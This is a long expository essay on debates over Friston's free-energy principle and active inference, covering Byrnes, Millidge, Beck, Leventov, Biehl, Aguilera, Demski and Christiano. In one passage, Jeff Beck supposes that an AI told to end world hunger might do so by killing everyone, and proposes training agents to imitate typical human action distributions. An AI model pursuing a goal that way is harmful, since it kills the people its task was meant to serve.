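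Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics passes the same test as Noether's theorem. A friend who refused to learn it would still run into nearly all of it when solving practical problems, such as almost any calculation in quantum mechanics. It makes some things harder to think about and others much easier, whereas in his experience the free-energy principle only makes things harder. Physicists also don't present contingent facts as consequences of Hamiltonian mechanics. Everyone would recognise the claim that stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics" as nonsense, because Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything and only some things burn hydrogen. So the parody works against Byrnes's headings, which make generality sound like a fault, but not against his argument.

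Hohwy and one of Byrnes's readers instead compare the principle with evolution. The reader wrote that a three-billion-year-old fossil rabbit would overturn the accepted history of life, but not the idea that replicators under environmental pressure evolve, which is tautologically true. The comparison is good only up to a point, because natural selection has premises that biologists can check one at a time, such as whether a trait is heritable, and when those premises hold, it rules out a great deal. Darwin wrote that a structure formed for the exclusive good of another species would annihilate his theory. Nobody in the discussion named anything as definite that an organism cannot do under the free-energy principle.

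*Explaining the Free Energy Principle to my past self*, a sympathetic introduction, starts from the anthropic principle. If you are reading a sentence, you exist, so the laws of nature must allow you to exist, and this limits the values that some physical constants can have. A truism can therefore lead to a substantive conclusion, but only with the help of physics, because someone has to work out which values would have prevented stars or chemistry. Similarly, you need to know some biology to get from "this organism persists" to a fact about its brain, which raises the question of how much the truism contributed.

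### Principle, mechanics and model

Friston prefers to compare the free-energy principle with Hamilton's principle of least action, and the comparison is common in the literature. In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) complain that the exact relationship between the two principles remains unclear, and they state in their subtitle that the free-energy principle is "not the new Hamilton's principle".

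In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Beren Millidge had already worked out how to make a fair comparison. Under the principle of least action, a system follows the path that minimises the action, a number physicists compute for each possible path using a function called the Lagrangian. One could presumably find a Lagrangian to fit any motion, so this principle can't be completely falsified either. Millidge then makes up a rival, the Principle of Prime Action, under which the action is always a prime number. With a suitable Lagrangian, it also fits every possible motion. It is still a much worse principle, because least action needs only simple Lagrangians. For a particle in empty space, the Lagrangian is just the kinetic energy, ½mv², and the resulting path is a straight line at constant speed. Millidge suspects Prime Action would need far uglier Lagrangians,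 though he admits he hasn't done the maths.

So unfalsifiable principles can be better or worse, and Millidge proposes to measure the difference with the Solomonoff prior, which gives a hypothesis less weight the longer the computer program needed to state it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a description of the world that takes ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. He thinks one could in theory score the free-energy principle this way, but that seems optimistic, because no program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly.

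Millidge's other tests are more practical. One is whether a principle has led to discoveries. Least action has an outstanding record, including Noether's theorem, but in 2020 he could not say which existing fields the free-energy principle had unified, and thought it was probably too early to tell whether it had produced advances outside itself. He also asks whether the systems people want to explain meet the principle's mathematical conditions. Probably nothing meets them exactly. For example, they require a kind of long-run steady state, but living things age and die. The principle may still hold approximately for systems that come close, just as physicists can treat a planet as a single point without much error, but Millidge says nobody knew how far a system could deviate from the conditions before the results stopped holding.

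This complicates Byrnes's view that the principle is true of living things by definition. Whether a brain meets the principle's conditions is an empirical question, so the claim that the principle applies to the brain could be false even if the principle itself could not be.

Millidge also co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) with Maxwell Ramstead and six others. The paper distinguishes between a principle, a mechanics and an empirical theory. A principle is a piece of mathematical reasoning that scientists use to derive a mechanics, which is a set of equations of motion for some class of systems. The equations become an empirical theory once someone ties their terms to measurable quantities, and experiments can then count for or against it. For a pendulum, the principle is least action, the mechanics is the equation for the swing, and the empirical theory is that equation applied to a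 particular weight on a particular string. Like Byrnes, the paper uses Noether's theorem as an example, and it says that scientists can apply such principles "more or less fruitfully".

Byrnes could accept this explanation of how an unfalsifiable principle can lead to falsifiable theories. He was asking whether the free-energy principle is a fruitful way to get them. A physicist studying a pendulum writes down its kinetic and potential energy, then derives the equations of motion from the principle of least action. A neuroscientist using the free-energy principle still has to write the generative model, which is the hard part, even according to Friston's own textbook. If the model then makes a correct prediction, most of the credit may belong to the person who wrote it rather than to the principle.

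Critics also accuse defenders of the principle of mistaking their mathematical map for the territory. Defenders reply that the principle is a theory of inferences about inferences, and that using it to model physical systems is not inconsistent. If they are right, the practice is legitimate, but it could still help no one.

### Beck's search for a definition

Jeff Beck told Byrnes that supporters embrace the criticism that the principle is a tautology, because they want a definition of an agent, or of any other thing, and a good definition is a tautology. His parallel with set theory refers to Russell's paradox. Mathematicians had assumed that any property defines a set, as being red defines the set of red things. Bertrand Russell considered the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. The set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, which is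 a contradiction.

Beck defines an agent's type by the long-run statistics of its Markov blanket, p(o, a), which give the probability of each combination of observation o and action a. On this account, a fish is something that keeps interacting with its surroundings the way fish do. Anything that remains a fish therefore stays fairly close to those statistics, and "minimising surprise" is a name for staying close to them.

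A definition can't be false, but it can fail to pick out what people wanted, and Beck's own remarks suggest that this one may. He says that replacing rewards with surprise doesn't quite work, for technical reasons, and that one can describe any part of any physical system as an optimal reward-seeking agent. Rocks would therefore qualify. People worried about AI were asking for narrower notions, such as life. Beck might answer that these will come later, with the general notion of a thing as their foundation, but he admits that he has no idea how to reach such an ambitious goal.

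Byrnes doubts that there is anything to find. He might explicitly deny something but act in other ways as if he believed it, and then even someone who knew everything about his brain would have no clear answer to whether he believes it. Beck also thinks the difficulty of saying where an agent ends shows that we need a better definition, while Byrnes thinks it shows that the boundary is arbitrary and not worth arguing about. The parallel with Russell doesn't settle this. Russell found a contradiction that mathematicians had to repair, but Beck doesn't show that the ordinary notion of belief is contradictory, and a notion can be vague without being contradictory.

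Beck concedes that the principle seems to add very little to reinforcement learning. He says its supporters are pursuing "physics inspired philosophy of mind" rather than trying to design better agents. He did suggest one use in AI safety. An AI told to end world hunger might do so by killing everyone. Instead of giving an AI a reward to maximise, engineers could record people's actions and the outcomes in some area of life, and train an agent to reproduce the same long-run distribution of actions and outcomes. They could then train a second agent to bring about somewhat better outcomes while keeping its actions as typical as before, which should rule out anything drastic.

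Byrnes liked the general aim but did not see where the distribution would come from. Most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and even a visible movement may be deliberate or caused by a gust of wind. The data also contain no examples of the outcomes that matter most from a very capable AI, such as a new invention. Since Beck holds that agents of this kind can be converted into reinforcement-learning agents and back, it isn't clear that engineers would need the free-energy principle to try his idea.

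### Leventov's general vocabulary

Leventov, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, published *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* the day after Byrnes's post. He rejects the argument from bacteria because he doesn't see what it means to call a framework a "starting point". He considers the principle's generality an advantage because it supplies concepts for classifying and comparing more specific theories.

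Leventov thinks this matters especially for alignment. In March 2023 he pointed out that nobody knew whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, would be a reinforcement-learning agent, a transformer or a swarm of simpler systems, or how its design would change afterwards. A safety plan that covers all of these needs terms that don't presuppose any one design. He argued that "reward" is too narrow because it fits reinforcement-learning agents but not language models. Besides the free-energy principle, he knew of only two other physics-based frameworks that were general enough.

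This is a better answer to Byrnes than the analogies with physics, because a shared vocabulary can be useful even if it implies nothing new. But the useful words come from active inference, and Leventov doesn't think active inference follows from the principle. He told Byrnes that active inference also assumes that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. On his account, the principle covers only beliefs about the present, contains no notion of choosing, and merely "sets the stage" for active inference. Someone could therefore adopt Leventov's definition of a goal and still ignore the principle, and Byrnes claimed only that he was entitled to ignore it.

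Byrnes then asked for an example of something that maintains itself, so that the principle applies to it, but is not an active inference agent. He would have guessed a room with a thermostat and a heater, but Leventov had already accepted that as an agent. If every self-maintaining thing is an active inference agent, we learn no more about a particular creature from the added assumptions than from the principle.

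When Byrnes asked where active inference misleads, Leventov said it is a poor model of people whose beliefs don't fit together, as in cognitive dissonance, and probably not very useful for understanding memory. Byrnes replied that this arguably put Leventov outside the group Byrnes was criticising, because in his experience people who write about active inference treat it as infallible and applicable to everything.

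### One concrete claim about the brain

In reply to the Hamiltonian parody, Byrnes said the crux was whether the principle leads people to concrete claims. He wants to hear a plausible claim about how the brain works that is obvious to someone who thinks in terms of the principle but not to someone who doesn't.

One commenter proposed a related standard, writing that it is a confusion to call a way of representing things a tautology, and that what matters is whether it allows some computation that was intractable before. Variational free energy easily meets this standard, since it lets one approximate a posterior without the intractable sum in Bayes' rule. But it does so as part of variational Bayes, which Byrnes exempts. Friston's derivation of predictive coding is probably the best candidate for a contribution to the theory of the brain, but a neuroscientist can likewise use it without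 any opinion on whether everything that persists minimises free energy.

Another commenter wrote that neuroscientists are interested in the principle because older concepts, such as homeostasis and feedback control, are real but don't work very well for complex, goal-oriented behaviour. The commenter said somebody should write a post about the evidence, but gave no example of a behaviour that the principle explains better.

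Byrnes's test is not entirely fair. He qualifies it with "from my perspective", and what comes easily to a physicist who thinks about reinforcement learning all day may not come easily to others. Hindsight is also a problem, because once someone has used the principle to reach a claim, other people can usually restate the claim without it, and may then find the restatement easier. A fairer test would be whether anyone reached a claim through the principle first. To show that, a supporter would have to name the claim, point to the step that depended on the principle, and say what happened when somebody tested it. Leventov's closest example was the Pong experiment, which the experimenters based on active inference, but Byrnes doubts that the neurons learned to play.

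## Does the mathematics prove what it is said to prove?

Steven Byrnes compared the free-energy principle with Noether's theorem, but a commenter under his post pointed out that textbooks on mathematical physics state and prove Noether's theorem. The commenter had spent a good deal of time on the primary sources for the free-energy principle and found no comparable statement and proof. One paper's title suggested that it would provide them, but the paper gave the principle in words and left out the equations that other papers rely on. The commenter asked whether anyone had written a textbook treatment and, if the principle isn't a theorem, how it could be unfalsifiable without being a mathematical truth.

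*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), by Beren Millidge, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley, is probably the closest thing to a textbook treatment. It requires only linear algebra, probability and basic differential equations. A long appendix, which they recommend to critical readers, covers the argument's assumptions and limits. Another commenter under Byrnes's post counted several dozen assumptions in the paper. A proof with many assumptions can still be sound, but it applies only to systems that satisfy them.

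Some of Friston's collaborators agree that the foundations were unfinished. The mathematician Lancelot Da Costa worked with Friston as a master's student. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he recalls realising that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations, although Friston had made considerable progress towards them. Da Costa devoted his doctorate to supplying them.

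### The derivation and its assumptions

Friston has published several versions of the argument. The one critics have examined most closely begins with random dynamics. Let x stand for everything that can change in a system and its surroundings. It changes at a rate f(x) + ω, where f, the flow, is the direction in which x tends to move from its present state, and ω is random noise. The argument assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next.

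It then assumes a steady state. The system keeps changing, but the probability p(x) of finding it in any given state does not. Friston is interested in steady states away from equilibrium, in which energy keeps passing through the system, as it does through a candle flame. The surprise of a state is now −ln p(x), with p the steady-state probability, and the flow takes this form:

**f(x) = (Q − Γ) × the slope of surprise at x**

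Γ measures the strength of the noise. Its term moves the system towards more probable states and offsets the spreading that the noise causes. The Q term, called solenoidal flow, moves the system among equally probable states, as a marble circles a bowl while it rolls towards the bottom. (The simpler versions assume that Q and Γ are the same everywhere.) So far the equation describes only a system that drifts back to where it is usually found, and does not yet involve perception.

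To account for perception, Friston applies his division of states into external, sensory, active and internal. External states may not directly change active or internal states, and internal states may not directly change sensory or external ones. Besides these limits on influence, the argument requires a condition on probability. The sensory and active states must form a Markov blanket, which means that internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active ones. The argument also requires certain entries of Q to be zero, so that the circulating flow does not cross between internal and external states.

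The last step treats the internal states as labels for beliefs. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston pairs the two, using the internal state as a label for the distribution, which he calls a belief. No internal state can be paired with two different distributions. On average, the internal states then move in the direction that reduces surprise, and also free energy if the beliefs are accurate. Friston concludes that the internal states look as if they were inferring the external states. This assumes that the average movement is a good guide to what the system does.

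### Biehl's counterexamples

Professional researchers, most of them academics, made the technical case against this derivation; it did not come from LessWrong. Byrnes does not use it because he grants the proof. Other forum writers borrow from it. The commenter who counted the assumptions then attacked one of them, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski refers readers to *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a critique by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues.

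In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's 2013 version of the principle, which treated the condition about influence as if it expressed the Markov blanket. They proved that neither condition implies the other. Their counterexample has one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable. Each variable decays towards zero at rate 1 and influences the others with strength −2/3, except where the condition forbids it. The internal and external variables never influence each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the exact values of the sensory and active variables are known.

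For a simpler example, suppose that in a house the outdoor temperature affects the wall, the wall affects the room, and nothing acts in the other direction. If all three settle at the same rate, with equal noise and with links as strong as the tendency to settle, the correlation between the room and outdoor temperatures is 0.18. For a fixed wall temperature it is −0.04 rather than zero. This is because the room's temperature depends partly on earlier wall temperatures. A room that is warm for its wall suggests that the wall has been cooling, so it is probably a little colder outside than the wall temperature alone would indicate.

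Biehl and his co-authors then granted both conditions and challenged the central result, which Friston calls the free energy lemma. According to the lemma, the flow of the internal and active states can always be written as a descent on free energy, using some belief encoded by the internal state alone. In one of their counterexamples, the external variable follows the active variable, while the internal variable is connected to nothing. The correct belief about the external variable depends on the active variable, so no function of the disconnected internal variable can match it. Although this system is artificial, it refutes the lemma, which is meant to hold for all systems.

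Their most damaging example satisfies the lemma. Four variables form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, and each affects its neighbours equally in both directions. Given a sensory value s, the correct belief about the external variable is a bell curve centred on s/2. Suppose the system's belief is instead always a bell curve of the same width centred on a fixed number μ. The divergence between this belief and the correct one is ½(μ − s/2)². Because this varies only with the sensory variable, it adds nothing to the slopes that govern the internal and active variables, and their movement is still a descent on free energy. If μ is 10 and s is 0, the divergence is 50 nats. By the lemma's standard, the system minimises free energy even though its belief is absurd and never changes.

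### Friston's reply

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accepted some of the observations but denied that any of them damaged the principle. They agreed that the condition about influence does not in general produce a Markov blanket, but said the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, a restriction that early presentations had not made explicit. They also excluded circulating flow between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other, which rules out the disconnected example.

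This repairs the argument by narrowing its scope. The strictest version allows no circulating flow between any of the four kinds of state, so they can interact only in a chain. Sensory states then cannot directly affect internal states, and active states cannot directly affect external ones, so Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still the right words. Friston and his co-authors think such chains may be common where forces have a short range, as in a cell whose membrane covers the filaments that move it. Their more general version allows both kinds of direct effect.

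On the absurd belief, Friston and colleagues replied that the size of the divergence doesn't matter. Adding a constant to free energy changes none of its slopes, so the system moves in the same way whether its beliefs are good or bad. But they admitted that nothing guarantees that the divergence is constant. Stipulating that the belief is always the correct posterior avoids the problem, but it makes free energy equal to surprise, and the equation then describes only the drift back to usual states with which the derivation began. They concluded that the principle is that one can always read systems settling into a steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimise variational free energy.

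Newer versions of the principle attach beliefs to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and his co-authors acknowledge that their counterexamples don't apply to these versions, but they regard them as a different theory. The most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so an observer could work out the system's "belief" from the blanket alone. It is then unclear why the inference should be attributed to the system's interior.

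### Does the average describe the system?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the newer version on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. Several of them, including Millidge and Buckley, had published work on active inference. The team found that exact Markov blankets appear only for special combinations of parameters. Removing the circulating flow between the four kinds of state is even harder, because each kind must then act on its neighbours exactly as strongly as they act on it. But living things depend on asymmetry, for example to keep the inside of a cell different from the outside.

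The pairing of internal with external states was less of a problem, since many linear systems have such a pairing. But they have it with or without a Markov blanket, so it is not evidence that a blanket has any effect.

Their deeper objection concerns the last step of the derivation, which replaces the rate of change of an average with the average of a rate of change. For example, an estimate of the outdoor temperature based on a wall thermometer changes whenever the reading does. Across all the occasions when the thermometer read 15 degrees, the outdoor temperature was rising on some and falling on others. In a symmetric system these changes cancel out, so their average rate is zero. Someone who treated that average as the estimate's rate of change would wrongly conclude that the estimate never changes.

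Aguilera and colleagues derived this mismatch and then simulated it. The path that followed the free-energy gradient drifted like a random walk, while the real one did not. To first order in the strength of the influences, the two agreed only if there was no noise and the agent sensed its environment without affecting it. In another example, a two-variable system spirals in towards its resting point although the average flow points away from it.

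Friston and his co-authors had already told Biehl that the inference appears only on average, and they compared this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to a repeated stimulus. Aguilera and his co-authors answer with a comparison from evolution. A population may maximise fitness on average, but knowing this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, which depends on its own history. If they are right, Byrnes could also have argued that the principle, even where it holds, may leave out most of what a particular creature does.

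The published commentaries conceded a good deal to the critics. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, though they thought the critics had misread the relation between surprise and free energy. They also credited the critique with much of the field's progress in understanding the formalism. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) found the derivations he discussed largely correct but did not consider them fatal to the principle. He accepted that the version built on steady-state probabilities is unsuitable for certain simple systems.

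### Blankets in large systems

Aguilera and his co-authors expected the problem to get worse in more complicated systems, because stronger and less regular influences create more links between inside and outside. They left this for future work. Defenders of the principle expect the problem to lessen as systems get more complicated.

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) worked out exactly when a lack of direct influence produces a blanket in systems whose steady state is Gaussian. In the linear case, if there is no circulating flow between internal and external states, the test uses two lists for each pair of an external and an internal state. One list records how strongly the external state circulates with each sensory state, and the other records how closely each sensory state is tied to the internal state. The products of the matching entries must add up to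 zero. Heins and Da Costa argue that in a large system with only local interactions, nearly all the entries are zero, so the two lists will almost never have nonzero entries for the same sensory state.

Suppose each list has three non-zero entries in random places. The chance that two lists don't overlap is 29 per cent with ten sensory states and 99.1 per cent with a thousand. But a thousand external and a thousand internal states make a million pairs, and about 9,000 of them will overlap. So the blanket becomes nearly complete, because leaks are rare, but it doesn't become exact. The places are also unlikely to be random in a real body, where neighbouring parts interact with the same patch of membrane. Heins and Da Costa themselves say that researchers still need to check whether realistic models meet their conditions.

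The same dispute came up under Byrnes's post. A commenter objected that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever derived a Markov blanket for a physical system, even approximately. Another commenter replied with a paper that introduces a "blanket index" for judging whether the assumption suits a given system, and quoted Maxwell Ramstead's summary of it. According to Ramstead, the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gets larger, so essentially all large systems have them "in the appropriate sense". This only partly meets the objection, because it is a general theorem and not a measurement of a cell or a brain. If almost any division of a large system has a blanket, finding one also does little to show that something is an agent, as some had hoped it would.

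### Organisms that grow and die

The commenter also objected that the environment has to be at a steady state, which seemed hard to reconcile with the evolution of nervous systems. The reply was that Friston means a steady state away from equilibrium, not the heat death of the universe. This corrects a possible misunderstanding but doesn't answer the objection, because even that kind of steady state requires fixed probabilities. A candle flame can stay much the same for an hour, but the probabilities change as a child grows up or a species evolves.

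Friston and his co-authors give a better answer in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), which reformulates the principle in terms of paths, meaning whole histories of a system over a period. This version assigns probabilities to paths, so it doesn't need the probability of each state to stay constant. An animal that grows and ages, for example, may have a usual course of life even though it has no fixed set of usual states. Sakthivadivel conjectured that a version of this kind would restore the principle's explanatory power for a broad range of physical systems. Roman Leventov thinks the change is significant enough that it may be unfair to judge the principle by work from before 2022.

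The path-based version of the free-energy principle removes the steady-state assumption, but it still relies on a division into internal, external, sensory and active states, so the questions about boundaries remain. Someone also still has to supply the probabilities of the paths. An organism lives only once, so these would have to come from a model of that kind of organism.

### Demski's objection to blankets as boundaries

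The reviewer of Byrnes's post who raised conservation of expected evidence also wrote that Markov blankets don't formalise the important things the way supporters imagine. Demski gives a reason, credited to Sam Eisenstat, in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023).

In a causal diagram of the world where each node stands for what is happening at one place and time, a Markov blanket is a set of nodes. For a rock that stays put or a planet on a predictable course, one can choose the right nodes in advance. But a cat may run left or right depending on where it hears a mouse. If the blanket encloses the places on the left, it encloses a cat in some histories and empty carpet in others. No fixed set of nodes contains all of the cat and nothing else in every history. Waiting to see which way the cat goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability model, not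 of one outcome.

A modeller could instead draw a diagram with a node for "the cat at noon", wherever the cat is. Demski answers that the modeller has then already identified the agent and no longer needs a Markov blanket to find it.

Demski later qualified the title with "Unless they're non-causal; see comments". The argument assumes that the blanket consists of nodes in the causal diagram. A variable such as "the state of the cat's skin, wherever the cat is" is a function of many nodes, not a single node, and given its value, the inside and outside of the cat might well be independent. So the argument leaves room for blankets defined this way, but it does rule out identifying the boundary from a low-level physical description alone, since somebody has to define the function that tracks the skin as the cat moves.

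Friston could reply that his states can be properties of particular molecules rather than places, and that molecules keep their labels as they move. That deals with the running cat, but the cat also eats, breathes and sheds, so it will be made of different molecules in ten years. A fixed list of molecules then fails for much the same reason as a fixed list of places.

### From the present to the future

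Leventov argues that even a flawless derivation would not yield active inference, because the free-energy principle contains no beliefs about the future. In the path-based version, the history of the internal states encodes beliefs only about the history of the external states over the same period.

Papers often call active inference a "corollary" of the principle. Leventov identifies the step from one to the other in a passage of *Path integrals*, which says that expected free energy, calculated from beliefs about the current state, gives the most likely "direction of travel" into the future. He found this step convincing "neither intuitively, philosophically, or scientifically", though he allowed that his own intuition might be at fault. Whether expected free energy can be derived at all is a separate dispute. In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues had sketched a connection in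 which the steady state encodes the agent's goals. But a steady state describes where a system usually is, which may not be where an agent is trying to go.

Leventov proposes treating active inference as "merely inspired by" the free-energy principle, not derived from it. Active inference then assumes that an agent has preferences and acts on them, so the principle doesn't have to explain where the preferences come from or why the agent acts on them. He considers these assumptions no more arbitrary than those reinforcement learning would need to serve as a general theory of agency.

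This separation protects active inference from most of the criticism above. Biehl and colleagues themselves say that their results don't affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. But Aguilera and colleagues observe that theories such as active inference draw much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the principle's mathematics, even though they don't depend entirely on it. If active inference is a separate set of assumptions, it loses that support and has to be justified by how well its models work.

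Leventov also thinks the main threat to active inference itself is its use of one probability distribution to cover everything an agent believes. He thinks most thinking systems can't combine their beliefs in this way. Suppose someone is sure, when asked about any two of three colleagues, that exactly one of the pair is lying. Each answer is coherent by itself. But if each colleague either lies or tells the truth, at least two of the three must be doing the same thing, so no single distribution over all three agrees with every answer. The person's beliefs depend on which question is asked, a problem Leventov calls intrinsic contextuality. He expects that a full theory of decisions will need the mathematics of quantum probability, which does not require one distribution to cover every question. When he wrote in 2023, researchers had begun to revise the free-energy principle along these lines,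 but nobody had yet produced a quantum version of active inference.

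## Is wanting something a kind of predicting it?

Active inference makes a claim about motivation that one can judge without deciding whether active inference follows from the free-energy principle. In its boldest form, the claim is that wanting something is a way of predicting it. On this view, the brain predicts that it has the thing, and the body makes the prediction come true. Schwarz attacked this idea with his pizza example, which reached many more readers when Alexander quoted it at length in 2018.

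On this account, people pick up a slice of pizza because their brains have predicted one. "This is clearly nuts," Schwarz writes. People reach for a slice because they know they aren't eating it yet and would like to be.

Schwarz sees two problems with this. The first is explaining where the false predictions come from. If they were only glitches in perception, it would be a miraculous coincidence that people mostly hallucinate things that are pleasant or good for their survival. Some other part of the mind must choose which false predictions to make, and that part plays the role of desire. The second problem is that people need an accurate picture of the present to act. To pick up a slice of pizza, they have to know where their arm is, where the pizza is and what is in between. It is hard to see how the brain could guide the hand to the plate if it represents the pizza as already in the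 mouth.

Schwarz suspected that Friston had something better in mind, and tried to reconstruct it. Suppose the brain keeps two probability functions, one for its beliefs about the present and one for its goals. It could get the second by conditioning the first on the goal. If someone wants a slice in their hand, the second function gives a high probability to an outstretched arm and to the feel of the crust. The brain then picks the act that would bring its beliefs closest to this target, while its beliefs about the present can stay accurate.

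This version still needs a source of goals. Reaching is worthwhile only because it leads to eating, so the brain would have to store the more distant goal and work back from it, perhaps with methods from control theory. Schwarz finds the repaired theory "much more plausible, and much less revolutionary". Perception and action no longer serve a single end, because the free energy that perception minimises is a completely different quantity from the one that action minimises. Schwarz isn't surprised that the two tasks are mathematically similar, since the parallels between updating on evidence and maximising expected utility are well known.

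### Byrnes on wanting and expecting

Steven Byrnes similarly objects that people can want something without expecting it, like a lottery player hoping for the jackpot, and can expect something without wanting it, like a patient on the way to a painful operation. He considers this obvious and thinks it is deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference. He had never seen anyone deal with the contradiction in a way that made sense to him.

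He draws a similar distinction between machines. A thermostat "predicts" that a room will stay at 20 degrees in the sense that it turns on the heater whenever the room gets colder. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather predicts in the ordinary sense. It produces a signal now that is supposed to match a different signal later, and if the two disagree, the model has to change. A forecaster who bet on tomorrow's temperature and then warmed the thermometer with a hairdryer would be cheating, but a thermostat makes its "predictions" come true in much the same way.

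Byrnes calls the thermostat's kind of prediction implicit and the supercomputer's explicit. He worries that using one word for both hides what is special about the cortex, which can build detailed models of the world and use them to plan. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he gives the example of someone who expects a falling ball to bounce. If it doesn't, they will expect it not to bounce next time, whereas a thermostat's set temperature doesn't change when the room is cold.

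In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov complained that Byrnes had not defined the two kinds of prediction. He pointed to a long philosophical dispute about whether an organism's "beliefs" are representations inside it or are implicit in how it behaves, but took no side. Byrnes later supplied a definition that doesn't depend on that dispute. It distinguishes the two kinds by what changes when a prediction fails, which is the model for the supercomputer and the room's temperature for the thermostat.

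Byrnes also complains that writers on free energy sometimes blur what an animal learns in its lifetime with what evolution has built into it. He noted this after reading a book by Mark Solms, and hasn't kept track of how often it happens. The distinction matters because forecasts and goals should respond differently to experience. An animal that spends a winter in the cold should come to expect cold but keep trying to stay warm. If a writer says only that the animal "has learned to expect warmth", readers can't tell whether a cold winter would change this. Leventov replied that good work on evolutionary learning within the framework had only begun to appear in 2022.

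### Why people aren't always wishful thinkers

If beliefs and desires changed by the same rule, we might expect people to believe whatever they wanted. Byrnes points out that he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a giant wad of cash. People do sometimes think wishfully, but much less than they might under a single rule. He believes this is because the brain works hard to keep beliefs and desires separate and updates them in different ways.

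He compares the brain to an actor-critic reinforcement-learning system with a model of the world added. The world model changes when its sensory predictions turn out wrong. The critic estimates how much reward a situation will bring, and changes when that estimate turns out wrong. The actor chooses what to do. Nothing in this design adjusts the world model to make its predictions more pleasant, so someone who finds their wallet empty expects less cash but wants it no less.

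Byrnes argues that the rules have to differ because the feedback is different. If a prediction about the wallet is wrong, the senses show what the right one would have been, but a failed plan to get rich doesn't show which plan would have succeeded, so the brain has to learn by trying things. He told Jeff Beck that writers on the free-energy principle make the problem of wishful thinking worse by mixing beliefs and desires into one framework. Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* was one of the first things he read on the subject, and he thinks much of his later progress consisted of unlearning its ideas.

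Leventov accepts that perception and action almost always run as separate algorithms, but he thinks people should also study the system they form together. People already do this with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that perception has no point without action. This is a good reason to study perception and action together, but it doesn't show that they learn by the same rule, and the two networks in Leventov's example have different goals.

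### Christiano's two algorithms

In the comments on Alexander's essay, Paul Christiano noticed another ambiguity. He distinguished two algorithms, A and B, that people might describe as "minimising prediction error".

In algorithm A, the agent first translates its preferences into optimistic beliefs, using a formula that gives better outcomes a higher probability. It then adjusts its other beliefs to fit, including its beliefs about what it will do, and acts accordingly. For example, an agent might start with the optimistic belief that it will be eating pizza in a minute, and see that the pizza is still on the plate. The best way to reconcile the two is to conclude that it is about to reach for a slice, so it does. This avoids Schwarz's second problem, because the optimistic belief is about the future and doesn't contradict anything the agent sees now. Christiano considers algorithm A equivalent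 to forming beliefs independently and then acting to get what one wants, and calls the optimistic beliefs "just an implementation detail".

In algorithm B, the agent plans its actions to minimize prediction error in its future observations. It might read a textbook to make better predictions, or lock itself in a dark room where there is little to predict. Christiano said B may sound simpler but is much more complicated to implement, and he found it hard to turn into anything that wasn't obviously wrong. He thought Friston intended B, but he was sceptical of it because it seemed implausible and didn't fit how people behave. He also said he had no special knowledge of the field.

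Christiano warned against treating evidence for one claim, that the brain uses predictions to carry out wishes that come from somewhere else, as evidence for another, that people fundamentally want their lives to be predictable. If experimenters showed that the brain starts a movement by predicting how the movement will feel, the result would fit the first claim but would not show that the second is true.

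Algorithm A has its own problem with wishful thinking. Suppose a traveller wants to be on time and thinks the roads are equally likely to be clear or jammed. A taxi is always on time on clear roads and on time half the time in a jam. A bus is on time 90 per cent of the time on clear roads and 10 per cent of the time in a jam. The traveller starts out equally likely to take either, assumes that they will be on time, and applies Bayes' rule. The probability that they take the taxi rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which is sensible. But the probability that the roads are clear also rises, from 0.5 to 0.76, although the traveller has learned nothing about the roads. A realistic traveller would use the first result to choose and ignore the second. So A is harmless only if the agent also keeps an unbiased forecast, as Byrnes recommends.

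In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), Millidge and his colleagues compared active inference with control as inference, which turns reward-maximising problems into problems of Bayesian inference. They found that control as inference strictly separates an accurate model of the environment from the agent's goals, while active inference writes the goals into the model, which then "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) likewise traces several problems with active inference to the way it combines the desired distribution with the generative model.

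### What defenders can say

Supporters of active inference can reply that "belief" is a technical term for a probability distribution. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire gives the agent a reason to change the world. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, point out that a probability distribution has no direction of fit by itself, because its direction depends on how the rest of the system uses it. So a model in which someone "believes" they will eat pizza need not describe a deluded person.

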